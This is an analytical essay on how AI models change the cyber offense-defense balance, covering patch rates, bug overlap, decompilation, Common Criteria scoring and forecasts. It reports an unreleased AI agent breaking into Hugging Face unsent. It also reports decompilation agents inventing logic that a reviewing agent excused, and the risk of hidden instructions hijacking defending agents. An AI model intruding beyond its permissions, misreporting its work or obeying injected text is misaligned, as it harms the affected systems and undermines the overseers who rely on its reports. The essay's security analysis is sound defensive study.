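Large programs contain more flaws than anyone had time to find, so attackers and defenders used to examine only small parts of them. Timothée Chauvin, who reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview with the research group Epoch AI, calls this sparse sampling. The two sides seldom found the same bug, so defenders' fixes rarely removed one that attackers had found. Fuzzing did not change this much because it took too much labor to set up for most software. Models need far less preparation, so defenders can search nearly everything. Chauvin calls this dense sampling, and it would leave attackers with no bugs to use if defenders found them all.

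Suppose a program has 100 bugs. The attacker finds each one with probability a, the defender finds each one with probability d, and the defender fixes every bug found. If the two searches are independent, the attacker is left on average with

100 × a × (1 − d)

usable bugs. When both sides find 5 percent, the attacker keeps 4.75 bugs, nearly everything the search turned up. When both find 50 percent, the attacker keeps 25. When both find 95 percent, the number falls back to 4.75. Tools that improve equally for both sides are therefore most dangerous when they are about half as good as they could be.

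Garfinkel and Dafoe published this model in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), before automated tools could do much of the work. They call the pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling and compare it to walling off a border. An enemy can go around a wall that covers only half the border, so doubling its length to cover the whole border more than doubles its value.

They also say the pattern holds only if the defender can cover every point of attack and covering a point makes it safe. Missile defense probably fails the first condition, because interceptors would get in each other's way long before they formed a wall around a ship. Adding missiles on both sides would then keep helping the attacker. Fixing bugs meets the first condition, since any one version of a program has a finite number of them. Lists of known malware fail it, because a gang can write a new program for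 each victim.

At both 5 and 95 percent, the attacker has an average of 4.75 bugs and a less than 1 percent chance of having none. This is also a problem for defenders because an attacker often needs only one good bug. For an even chance that the attacker has none, both sides would have to find about 99.3 percent of the bugs. Browsers are safer than this suggests, since an attacker usually has to chain several flaws together. For most other software, a defender who finds nearly every bug can still lose. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* makes the related point that a single fix has large value if a program has six vulnerabilities and negligible value if it has 6,000. HackerOne sells vulnerability-finding services, but the arithmetic is sound.

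Chauvin estimates that Mythos Preview, earlier models and fuzzing together found 70 to 80 percent of the severe flaws in the code they covered, reasoning that such flaws are often easy to see for someone reading the right lines. Chauvin makes exceptions for mistakes in releasing memory (such as the serious HTTP/2 flaw in curl), mistakes that depend on timing, and weaknesses in cryptographic protocols. If the estimate is right and attackers get equally good tools, a and d are both about 0.75 and the attacker keeps about 19 bugs in 100, not far below the peak.

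Equal skill is an unrealistic assumption. If the defender always finds twice the attacker's share of bugs, the attacker's maximum falls from 25 bugs to 12.5. If the attacker always finds twice the defender's share, it rises to 50. Access to source code and early access to models, as in Project Glasswing, favor defenders of well-run projects. Attackers have the advantage where no defender is searching for bugs.

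### When only some machines get the fix

The calculation so far assumes that every fix reaches every machine at once. If only a share u of systems install fixes, the average system is left with

100 × a × (1 − u × d)

bugs that the attacker can use. At 60 percent installation, the figure for two sides that each find 95 percent of the bugs rises from 4.75 to about 41. Even this is too hopeful, because attackers can also learn from the fixes themselves. If they can exploit every published fix, they gain all the defender's discoveries on machines that have not been updated, which adds up to 100 × (a × (1 − d) + (1 − u) × d).

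| Share of bugs each side finds | Everyone installs fixes | 60% install fixes | 60% install, and attackers learn from every fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8 | 4.9 | 6.8 |
| 25% | 19 | 21 | 29 |
| 50% | 25 | 35 | 45 |
| 75% | 19 | 41 | 49 |
| 95% | 4.8 | 41 | 43 |

When 60 percent of systems install fixes, the danger rises and then stays high. The second formula also has a threshold at one half, below which improving both sides' tools always helps the attacker.

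Murphy and Stone object to the theory on similar grounds. They argue that reasoning about the offense-defense balance assumes defenders notice a risk and can spend money on it quickly enough, and that many companies do neither. If u were only 32 percent, the share of British businesses with a two-week update policy, and each side found 95 percent of the bugs, the average system would be left with 66 usable bugs.

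Fixes have long been slow to reach vulnerable systems. In 2017, the WannaCry malware infected hundreds of thousands of computers and did more than $4 billion of damage, even though Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that became public in 2014, had a simple fix. But many manufacturers had built OpenSSL into industrial controllers and network equipment, and their customers had to wait weeks for each manufacturer to update its product. Some of those manufacturers had gone out of business.

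Waiting to be attacked before spending on security is also riskier than it was. Murphy and Stone point out that security staff are already scarce, so if attacks rise across the economy, many companies will try to hire the same people at once. They expect AI to help these firms in some ways. An agent that inventories every machine might have found the server that Equifax forgot, and better code from large software companies will reach smaller companies through ordinary updates. But an inventory tool has to fit each company's mix of systems, which takes money and staff.

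Chauvin agrees that updates are the weak point and expects a difficult 2026 and 2027 before defenders benefit. In Chauvin's view, attackers have had more useful bugs than time to exploit them. In 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added about 240 entries to its list of exploited flaws, while about 4,000 new flaws were rated critical. If writing an exploit takes little effort, attackers could work through much more of that backlog.

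*AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that Project Glasswing's more than 23,000 findings had led to 126 published entries and one confirmed attack by the middle of 2026. There have been few attacks partly because few entries have been published, and attackers cannot study a fix that nobody has released. CyberScoop adds that none of the major bug-hunting models had been running for the whole first half of the year. These data could mean either that the danger has been delayed or that it was overestimated.

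### How often both sides find the same bug

If attackers and defenders tend to find the same bugs, the attacker keeps fewer of them. Let ρ be the correlation between the two searches, 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always find the same things. When both sides find a share x of the bugs, the attacker keeps

100 × x × (1 − x) × (1 − ρ)

so a correlation of 0.5 cuts the worst case from 25 bugs to 12.5. Garfinkel and Dafoe noted that automated tools might raise the correlation, since people search in more varied ways than software does. They thought this could offset the attacker's early advantage.

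For human researchers, the overlap seems to have been small. Security researchers argued in 2005 that attackers were unlikely to have found the same bugs as defenders, and Garfinkel and Dafoe thought RAND's data supported this but did not settle it. Models have increased the overlap. Willy Tarreau, who helps maintain the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), said that its security list used to get two or three reports a week and now gets five to ten a day. In remarks quoted by Willison (2026), he said that duplicate reports of the same bug now arrive daily, which had never happened before.

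Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the Linux security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* guidelines now tell people to treat any bug they found with AI help as already public, because several researchers often find the same bug on the same day.

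In the mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Douglas Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that people report maybe a third of its valid security bugs more than once. If criminals' discoveries overlapped with those reports to the same degree, two thirds of the bugs they found would remain unreported. The real overlap could be higher or lower. Many reporters use the same few tools in obvious ways, but an attacker can deliberately look elsewhere, for instance in code that public fuzzing reports show nobody has covered.

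Controlled tests also show partial overlap. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical runs of a model-based bug finder on Pillow, a Python image library. Each run reported between 125 and 147 findings, and together they produced 243. Fifty-six appeared in every run and 55 in only one. If the runs had been independent, with an equal chance of reporting each finding, fewer than one on average would have appeared in all ten. The runs therefore had much in common, but a defender who scanned once would have missed about 100 findings that somebody else might get by repeating the scan.

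Repeated runs give the most consistent results on the easier bugs. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compares models with Snyk Code, a conventional code scanner, by running each model five times on the same JavaScript programs. Of the scanner's known flaws that a model found at least once, 85 percent appeared in all five runs. Only 14 percent of the models' additional reports appeared in all five, and half appeared just once. Some of those additional reports are surely false, which would also make them inconsistent across runs. But the pattern suggests that defenders who use common tools will remove the bugs that everyone's tools find, while attackers may still find some of the rest. Defenders can reduce the number left by running several models several times each.

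An embargo protects nobody if many people find a bug at once, as the Linux developers concluded. Bagnall still sees a case for releasing fixes to everyone at the same time, because attackers can now easily learn from them.

### Programs that keep changing

The example starts with 100 bugs and adds none, but programmers write new code every day. Suppose they add ten bugs a month and each side finds the same share of the remaining bugs every month. If every fix takes effect at once, the attacker ends up holding the following number of bugs that the defender has not found.

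| Share each side finds per month | Bugs the attacker holds in the long run |
|---|---|
| 5% | 97 |
| 50% | 7 |
| 95% | 0.5 |

When searches repeat every month, the attacker's gain no longer peaks in the middle. At 5 percent a month, the attacker eventually finds most bugs too, and finds about half of them before the defender does. Better tools shorten the time a bug stays open, which hurts the attacker at every level. The peak at 50 percent therefore applies only to a single sweep through old code that nobody had searched thoroughly before, as happened with much open-source software in 2026.

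Developers can do even better by searching new code before they release it, because attackers never get the bugs they remove. Chauvin expects this to make new software largely free of vulnerabilities. Murphy and Stone think each line of new code will be safer but take no position on the total number of vulnerabilities, because AI also lets people write many more lines. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (Schneier on Security, April 2026) described programs that people generate with AI on request as generally full of vulnerabilities. Mozilla and other large developers already search their code with models, but someone who asks a chatbot for a small business program probably does not.

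### Commodity skills and networks that repair themselves

Bug counts don't measure how many people can carry out attacks. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, October 2025), Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron argue that AI can turn rare expertise into a commodity and give average criminals an outsized advantage. They expected the most skilled people to keep an edge for the time being. An agent no more skilled than a good human attacker can still be useful if it is faster, works on more targets at once or covers more kinds of work.

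The evidence since then mostly supports their view of average criminals. Most models Forescout tested in 2025 failed at basic vulnerability research. By 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*, all the tested models passed, and half could write a working exploit on their own. Two widely available models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, did so without elaborate instructions. The advantage of the most skilled people looks less secure than in 2025, because GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did original research when they broke into Zero Energy.

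The three authors also describe how defenders could use the same skill. Companies might run agents that find and patch vulnerabilities in the software they use, including software from other vendors, without waiting for official updates. Schneier's essay of April 2026 calls the result a self-healing network. It would push u, the share of systems with the fix in the earlier formula, close to 100 percent, which would help most organizations more than finding extra bugs. Agents could also share their discoveries, so that one company's fix protects everyone who uses the same program.

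Before customers could fix software themselves, licenses would have to change, because vendors now control when customers get a patch. Nobody has settled who is liable when a customer's own fix breaks something. The fixes would also have to be correct, which passing tests does not guarantee. The faulty patches in the follow-up study of DARPA's contest had passed every automatic test. Some devices cannot accept updates, and for those Schneier suggests filters that use AI to block attacks before they reach the old software.

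Another unknown, which Schneier calls "a biggie," is whether attackers can manipulate the defending agents, for example by hiding instructions in text the agents read. An agent with permission to change software across a whole network would be an attractive target, since whoever misled it could change that software too. A self-healing network therefore depends less on slow human staff, but it also needs agents that resist such tricks.

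### Attacks are easier to check than defenses

In *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend*, Futurum Group analyst Fernando Montenegro (2026) thinks attackers have the advantage for a more basic reason, which is the way developers train models. A model improves quickly at tasks where a program can check whether each attempt succeeded, because it can practice thousands of times without a person judging the results. A program can check whether an exploit runs, but a defense that nobody has broken may be sound or may not have faced the right attack yet. Montenegro concludes that better models will widen the gap about as often as they narrow it.

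This explains why models learned to write exploits sooner than they learned to run a company's security. It also fits the finding that models judge the severity of bugs badly, since no automatic test measures how much harm a bug would do to real users. But attack and defense share many tasks. Mozilla used the same automatic check, a test that triggers the flaw, to find bugs so it could fix them. A strength meter can use a guessing model to score a password before an attacker tries to guess it.

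Montenegro accepts that some defenses can be checked and expects companies to move toward them. A team can test whether a fix closes a particular hole, or whether one part of a network can still reach another. It can also replace passwords with passkeys, which are login keys stored on the user's device, to remove the risk of guessing and of most phishing. Checking is hardest in detection, where someone has to decide whether an alert shows a real intruder. Montenegro also forecasts that buyers will reward vendors who can prove their claims. Futurum advises technology companies, some of which would benefit from that, but the argument about checking doesn't depend on the forecast.

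In an incident in July 2026, models were used in both the attack and the defense. An autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and moved between its systems over a weekend in thousands of short steps. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, to analyze more than 17,000 events the agent had left behind. OpenAI later identified the intruder as one of its own unreleased models. The agent's success was clear as soon as it had access, while the defenders had to reconstruct what had happened.

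Mathematical proof could narrow the difference. A computer can check a proof that a program meets its specification for every possible input, not only the inputs someone has tested. Murphy and Stone think this formal verification may become realistic for well-equipped companies but not for those with old software and few security staff. A proof also doesn't cover attacks that the specification leaves out, such as logging in with a stolen password.

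### Whether models replace experts or make them faster

Hacking contests allow a direct comparison of people with and without AI. In a capture-the-flag contest, teams break into practice systems and submit hidden strings, called flags, as proof. The security training company Hack The Box runs several of these contests, and its report *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* covers two that are easy to confuse.

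The first is the 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark for company security teams. Ninety-three accounts belonged to AI agents, spread over 54 teams, although only 46 of them were active. Agent accounts appeared in 17 of the top 25 teams (68 percent) but only 16 of the next 75 (21 percent). They made up 2.7 percent of registered accounts and submitted 4.2 percent of the flags, about 1.6 times as many per account as the average. People may also have used AI through their own accounts, which this count would miss.

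The ranking does not show that agents made those teams good, because strong teams may have been the first to adopt them, as Hack The Box acknowledges. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* notes that the teams that least needed help brought agents. The typical flag came in after 13.8 hours in 2026, down from 26.1 hours in 2024, but the challenges, entrants and tools had all changed, so AI explains only an unknown part of the drop.

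The better test came from the NeuroGrid contest of November 2025, where teams with AI and teams without it worked on the same challenges.

| NeuroGrid result | AI-augmented teams compared with human-only teams |
|---|---|
| Solve rate, all active teams | 3.2 times as high |
| Solve rate, top 5 percent | 1.69 times as high |
| Speed, elite teams | 3 to 4 times as fast |
| Challenges solved by the best team | 32 of 36, against 36 of 36 |

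AI therefore helped weaker teams mainly by letting them solve problems they would otherwise have failed, and stronger teams mainly by saving time. AI's advantage shrinks among the top teams partly because a team that already solves 30 of 36 challenges can solve at most a fifth more. Teams also chose whether to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Hack The Box sells training, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that human expertise is becoming more valuable, but its best human team did solve four more challenges than the best AI team.

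Replacing experts lowers the one-time cost F, because a novice who can now solve harder problems no longer has to buy or learn the skill. Amplifying experts lowers the cost per target m, because an expert who works three times as fast can attack three times as many targets. Both hurt organizations that relied on being too much trouble to attack, though the first brings in new attackers and the second lets existing ones attack more.

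The human lead in NeuroGrid dates from before Mythos Preview and the Astra models, so it is weak evidence about the end of 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra still solved none of Irregular's top-level challenges, but it solved 63 percent of the easy ones, up from 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. By that measure, the hardest work still required people, while models could do much more of the easier work that most criminals need.

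## Which defenses depend on scarce attacker effort

People who write security rules seldom state how much labor they assume an attack takes. A company that allows 30 days to install updates, or keeps an old program running because nobody has ever attacked it, is assuming that skilled attackers will stay scarce. Seven assumptions of this kind are common, and some already no longer hold.

### Human-chosen passwords behind fast hashes

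A human-chosen password stored with a fast hash is safe only if attackers can't work out how people choose passwords. Relying on that was already unsafe long before neural networks, and trained models barely change the risk. They help attackers more against slow hashes, but a site can cancel most of that advantage by making the hash even slower.

A thief who steals passwords stored with a fast hash will probably recover most of them. If amateurs using public models recovered as many slow-hashed passwords in a cracking contest as professionals using private rules, that would be a sign that slow hashes were failing too.

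### Targets too small for a specialist's time

Small firms and obscure programs have relied on being unprofitable to attack. Models make attacking them cheaper, but there is little evidence so far that criminals have moved to smaller targets. Attackers exploited flaws that Google rates below high risk no more often in 2026 than in 2025. That rate should have risen if criminals were turning to awkward, less profitable targets.

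The risk to targets that rely on being too small to be worth attacking will probably grow in 2027, once criminals can download a model like GPT-6 Astra. Small firms with internet-facing software are likely to suffer first, since criminals already know how to extort money from firms. Individuals will probably be affected later because thieves still need accomplices to move stolen money. Small size will have stopped protecting targets when exploits appear for programs with a few hundred users, or when police and insurers report that the typical ransomware victim is getting smaller.

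### The patch window

Taking 30 or 60 days to install a fix is safe only if attackers need about that long to turn the fix into an exploit. Attackers are now faster than that with popular software that faces the internet, as BeyondTrust's customers found. Organizations still have time to patch most other software, because attackers ignore nearly all published flaws.

Obscure products will probably lose that time next, as automated patch analysis spreads. VulnCheck's count of flaws attacked within a month of publication has hardly changed while disclosures have soared. If the count starts rising with disclosures, a shortage of labor had been limiting attackers. If it stays flat, they had little interest in attacking more flaws, and faster exploit-writing will matter less than many people fear.

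### Secret disclosure periods

Keeping a flaw secret for 90 days works if nobody else finds it in that time and a vague hint is useless to outsiders. Both conditions now hold much less often in open source, where several people often find the same bug and an AI agent can use such a hint to find the flaw.

The number of finders matters more than it seems to. Suppose, for illustration, that one finder in 20 is hostile. A bug with a single finder then has a 5 percent chance of reaching an attacker before the fix. A bug that ten people find has a chance of

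1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

Open-source projects will probably keep flaws secret for only weeks or, like curl, stop keeping minor flaws secret at all. Longer secrecy still makes sense for hardware flaws, which take months to repair and which few laboratories can look for. A project could test the assumption that attackers won't find a flaw while it is secret by counting how many of its secret flaws were attacked before the agreed disclosure date, and it could publish the number.

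### Closed code

A company that sells only the compiled program keeps its source code private. Outsiders who want to read the source must reconstruct it from the machine instructions, which is called decompilation. Many vendors count on this being slow.

Hobbyists who rebuild old video games knew best how slow reverse engineering was. In the strictest form of their work, matching decompilation, they write source code that compiles into exactly the same bytes as the original game. A game of moderate size took several active volunteers years, according to Encounter, the pseudonymous administrator of decomp.dev, which hosted tools and tracked such projects. Encounter closed the site on October 15, 2026, as Koebler (2026) reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*. Models such as GPT-6 Astra had sped up the work so much that outsiders were copying volunteers' half-finished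 projects, letting AI complete them and releasing the results. In November, McClure (2026) wrote in *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* that some communities had given up altogether.

The headlines understate how much of the work volunteers had done. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* reports that many of the finished games rested on five or six years of human effort, and that AI mostly completed the last stretch, where such projects used to stall. The free tools had also improved. Matching decompilation suits an agent unusually well because it can repeatedly compare its output with the original bytes without a person grading the work.

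Other projects started from scratch. In *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero*, the developer gambiconf built a system that matched 74 percent of a set of benchmark functions. The system then matched 51 percent on an untouched Game Boy Advance game from 2001 with unusually large functions. In Quesma's *I recompiled an old game from WinXP and PowerPC binaries*, somebody with no decompilation experience describes getting a small puzzle game to run on current Apple computers.

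Without an automatic check, the agents' work was much worse than it appeared. Heumann (2026), in *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, describes three months of rebuilding a popular first-person shooter, at first with four agents running on ordinary paid subscriptions. Within a month they had covered about 80 percent of the game, which started up and loaded its maps. The code was easy to read, but it was wrong because the agents had invented some of the logic and left out other parts. The agent that reviewed their work accepted their written reasons for departing from the original. Heumann concluded that the project needed an automatic pass or fail for every function. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, 83 percent of functions eventually matched the original byte for byte.

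An attacker needs much less than that. A flaw may sit in a single function, and the attacker can test a suspected flaw on the original program. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had found vulnerabilities in closed-source browsers and operating systems. Closed code is therefore already a weak defense for a program that any customer can copy. It still protects software that runs only on the vendor's servers, since outsiders never get a copy, and it partly protects programs locked inside a chip, which somebody has to extract before any model can read them.

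In 2027, vendors of closed software will probably get a surge of bug reports like the one open-source projects got in 2026, although licenses that forbid decompilation will discourage some honest researchers but not criminals. Duplicate reports from unconnected people would show that the surge had started. A worse sign would be attackers starting to use zero-days in closed products that few specialists had ever studied.

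### Hardened networks taking weeks to breach

A well-built network is supposed to slow an intruder long enough for somebody to notice. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took control of AISI's hardest simulated network in less than a day, but nobody was defending it. A security team that watches its alarms might still stop attackers who use such a model.

Companies should stop counting on having weeks to respond to an intrusion, though it is too early to say that staffed defenses fail. A test against active defenders would be more informative than another test on an undefended network. In real incidents, speed alone doesn't show that an attack ran without people, because human crews already move quickly through badly run networks. Strong evidence would be an intrusion that went from first login to control of a well-run network within hours, with security staff on duty and no person directing the attack.

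### Trust in ciphers

Nobody has proved that AES, the cipher that protects most stored and transmitted data, is hard to break. People trust it because cryptographers have attacked it publicly since 1998 with almost no progress. A 2011 attack on the full cipher reduced the work of finding a 128-bit key from 2^128 steps to about 2^126, a roughly fourfold saving with no practical use.

Failed attempts to break a scheme are only as reassuring as the effort behind them. SIKE was a scheme meant to resist quantum computers, and the idea behind it had survived about ten years of study when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in 2022. Their program recovered a key in about an hour on one processor core. The attack depended on mathematics from 1997, in a field that few cryptographers followed. People who knew both subjects were scarce, but a general-purpose model has that kind of breadth.

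Suppose experts have spent E years of labor on a scheme without breaking it, and nobody knows anything else about it. A crude rule then puts the chance that it survives another k × E years of labor at

1 / (1 + k)

If models doubled the total effort, a scheme's chance of staying unbroken would be 50 percent, and if they multiplied the past effort by ten, it would be about 10 percent. The rule is much too pessimistic for AES, because cryptographers understand in some detail why the standard methods fail against it, and more effort won't help if no shortcut exists. The rule is more reasonable for young schemes that only a few dozen people have studied.

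Some of the published AI results in this field attack the mathematics of encryption. In 2019 Aron Gohr trained a neural network on a version of Speck, a small cipher designed by the US National Security Agency, that had been cut from 22 rounds of scrambling to 11. The network helped reduce the work of recovering a key from about 2^46 encryptions to 2^38. In 2022 Emily Wenger and colleagues used the kind of network that underlies language models to attack the mathematical problem behind the newest quantum-resistant standards. It recovered secrets in small cases where most of the secret's digits were zero. Neither result threatened a full-strength standard. But both used specialized models, and general-purpose models have since become strong at research mathematics, so these results are weak evidence about what AI will be able to do in the next few years.

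The other kind concerns the software that carries out the encryption. Anthropic said in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had found weaknesses in some of the most widely used encryption libraries, all caused by coding mistakes. The OpenSSL flaw that Google found in 2024 with a machine-written fuzzing harness is of the same kind. These are ordinary vulnerabilities that a patch removes.

Replacing a broken cipher would not protect traffic that an attacker had already recorded. For new connections, browsers and websites increasingly combine an old scheme with a quantum-resistant one, so an attacker has to break both. AES will most likely remain secure through the decade, and a newer scheme is more likely to be broken. Cryptographers should get some warning before AES is broken. For more than 20 years, the best shortcuts, apart from the 2011 one, have reached only seven of the ten rounds in its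 128-bit version. A credible attack on eight rounds would be a reason to start planning a replacement.

### Points for effort: the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria, an international standard for product certification, specifies how much protection governments think scarce skill provides. Licensed laboratories test products such as firewalls, smart cards and office printers under the standard, and governments recognize one another's certificates. When a laboratory finds a way to break a product, it scores how hard the attack is. Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the manual for evaluators, defines this score, called the "attack potential", as the total of points awarded under five headings.

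| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; a month 4; rising to 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; several kinds of expert 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialized 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke kinds 9 |

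A hypothetical attack on an office printer lets a stranger on the network read stored documents. It needs only public information, unlimited access and standard equipment, so the last three factors score zero.

| | Expert, one month | Proficient user, one day |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 | 0 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 |
| Everything else | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 3 |
| Attack potential | Enhanced-Basic (10 to 13) | Basic (0 to 9) |
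| Resistance levels the product can still claim | The lowest two of five | None |

The drop from ten points to three changes the rating. At ten points, a product that claims one of the lowest two levels can keep its certificate, and the laboratory lists the flaw as a residual vulnerability. At three points, the product fails at every level. The ten-point score was already close to the cutoff, since it would have been eight if the expert had needed only two weeks.

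Certificates issued this year depend on these numbers. Common Criteria's *Publications* lists the 2022 manual as current, and Combitech's *Current certifications* lists 2026 certificates issued under it for a multifactor login product from OpenText and office machines from Kyocera. Both were evaluated against packages that require resistance only to Basic attackers. Under the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022), laboratories need not test flaws that seem to require a stronger attacker than the certificate assumes. A certified product may therefore contain known or suspected flaws that an evaluator set aside because exploiting them seemed to require too much effort from an attacker.

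The manual is less clear about how an evaluator should score a language model. Under its rules, tools can replace expertise, especially when they are freely distributed. If the model counts as specialized equipment, the one-day attack scores seven and the printer still fails. But the manual's definition of bespoke equipment includes very sophisticated software and equipment whose distribution is controlled. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI sells only to approved customers, reasonably fits that description. The attack would then score 3 + 7 = 10, and the printer would keep its certificate. It would lose the certificate once somebody released an equally good model to the public, even though neither the printer nor its flaw had changed.

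Time and expertise account for at most 27 of the 57 points available, so products differ in how much protection a model could remove. An attack that takes several kinds of expert more than six months scores 27, above the scale's "High" band, and a good enough model could in principle remove nearly all of those points. An attack that needs difficult access, bespoke equipment and sensitive information scores 24, even if a novice carries it out in a day. But sensitive information can include closely guarded source code, and decompiling the product may recover much the same thing. If the printer attack had needed such source code, it would have scored 17, or "Moderate", and a model that could decompile the program and write the exploit would reduce that to the same three points.

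Smart cards have their own scoring tables (GlobalPlatform, 2026), and their attackers usually need to hold the card and own laboratory equipment. The European Union's scheme has a separate document for hardware devices with security boxes, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025).

The manual warns that its values are not mathematically proven and may need adjusting for particular technologies. Standards bodies' work on AI largely concerns products that contain it. CCUF (2026), a forum of Common Criteria users, lists projects on evaluating AI functions and on applying attack potential to deep-learning technology. Scoring an attacker who uses AI to attack an ordinary printer is a different problem, and a simple start would be a rule that counts any publicly available model as standard equipment.

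### Defenses that rest on something else

Long random keys, hardware authenticators, enforced rate limits, memory-safe languages and machine-checked proofs would still work even if every attacker were an expert. However, each depends on being built correctly, and cheap labor makes it easier to find mistakes in how it was built.

A 128-bit key is secure only if it is generated with enough randomness. In 2006 a maintainer of Debian, a version of Linux, removed some lines from its copy of OpenSSL to silence a warning. For nearly two years afterward, the key generator had only 32,768 possible starting points on a given type of computer, so an attacker could list every key it could produce. The keys looked normal, and someone had to study the code to find the flaw.

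Hardware authenticators hold a private key inside a chip and use it to answer a login challenge. In 2024 Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French security firm, extracted the key from a widely used model, the YubiKey 5, by measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions. The chip's flawed library had passed about 80 high-level Common Criteria evaluations over 14 years. The attack took deep expertise, roughly $11,000 of equipment, and physical possession of the victim's device. Models may supply the expertise, but a criminal in another country still can't get the device. Stealing the session after the user logs in, or talking a help desk into resetting the account, is far easier.

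A rate limit caps the number of guesses regardless of what the attacker knows, but it has to be strict. The Common Criteria manual works through the example of a terminal whose users choose pass numbers of at least four digits, with no repeated digits and no runs, which leaves at least 5,026 possibilities. The terminal allows 60 guesses an hour, so an attacker succeeds after about 42 hours on average, and the manual gives this attack a single point. If the terminal locked permanently after ten wrong guesses and users chose at random, the attacker's chance of success would fall to 0.2 percent. Programmers also make mistakes when implementing limits. In 2024 the firm Oasis Security found that Microsoft's limit on six-digit login codes applied to each login session separately. Until Microsoft fixed this, an attacker using many sessions had an even chance of getting in after about 70 minutes.

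Memory-safe languages such as Rust rule out most mistakes like the table overflow in Firefox and the HTTP/2 flaw in curl. Google reported in 2025 that Android's older C and C++ code had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, while its Rust code had 0.2. Rust lets programmers switch off some checks in marked sections, and attackers will surely point their models at those sections first. Rust also doesn't prevent logic mistakes. The login flaw behind the first zero-day that Google attributes to criminals using AI was a logic mistake, and it could have occurred in Rust code too.

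A machine-checked proof is the strongest of these defenses and takes the most work. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system core, took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code, and it assumed that the hardware behaved as documented. In 2017, researchers at the University of Washington reported finding 16 bugs in three other systems with proofs. None was in the part that the proofs covered. The bugs came from wrong assumptions about things outside the proofs, such as how the operating system handles files, and from errors in the specifications and checking tools. An attacker with unlimited labor would look for bugs in those places. Defenders can also use models to write proofs, and they don't have to trust the model because a computer can check its proofs.

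### Official forecasts against events

The NCSC has published two assessments of AI and cyberattacks. In the first, which was published in January 2024 and covered the period to 2025, it judged that advanced uses of AI were unlikely before 2025 and would be limited to groups with good training data, expertise and money. For example, it said that AI could produce malware that evades detection only if trained on good exploit data, which a few highly capable states might have.

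The NCSC's assessment got the timing about right, but its reasoning was wrong because it considered specialized models, for which training data are scarce. General-purpose models such as Mythos Preview were not limited by this shortage, so access spread to people the assessment had ruled out.

The second assessment came out in May 2025 and covers the period to 2027. It uses the British intelligence services' likelihood scale, on which "almost certain" means at least 95 percent, "highly likely" means 80 to 90 percent, "a realistic possibility" means 40 to 50 percent and "unlikely" means 25 to 35 percent.

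| NCSC forecast, May 2025 | Likelihood given | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes parts of intrusions more effective, so attacks grow more frequent and intense | Almost certain | Largely borne out; the NCSC has seen a sharp rise in AI-driven attacks since September |
| The time from disclosure to exploitation, already down to days, shrinks further | Almost certain | Borne out on the averages, though most flaws never come under attack |
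| AI-enabled intrusion tools reach more states and criminals | Highly likely | Borne out; attackers use downloadable models and resold access |
| Fully automated, advanced attacks from start to finish before 2027 | Unlikely | Done in a test; disputable in the real world |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defenses do not keep up | Realistic possibility | Undecided |

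The three confident forecasts were safe because each extended a trend already under way, but the fourth was riskier. With less than a month of 2026 left, its result depends on what counts as an automated attack. Models given only a goal compromised AISI's test network, but they started inside it. In Google's November case, no person was involved in turning patches into exploits, but that is only one stage of an attack. The closest real event is the July break-in at Hugging Face, which was automated but not an attack in the usual sense, because no attacker had sent OpenAI's agent. Events with a 25 to 35 percent chance happen quite often, so the forecast would not be a bad one even if this event occurred. Still, it was a mistake to treat "unlikely" as a reason to put off preparing until 2027.

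AISI also underestimated the pace, and newer models exceeded even its revised estimate. Official bodies underestimated it both times, which is a reason to read their current forecasts as cautious. One of those forecasts is the NCSC chief's warning of unprecedented numbers of incidents, and the agency's counts for 2027 will show whether it was right.

According to the 2025 assessment, a divide would also almost certainly open between systems that kept pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that did not. This divide already appears in defenders' records, where Mozilla fixes flaws far faster than the volunteers who maintain most open-source projects.
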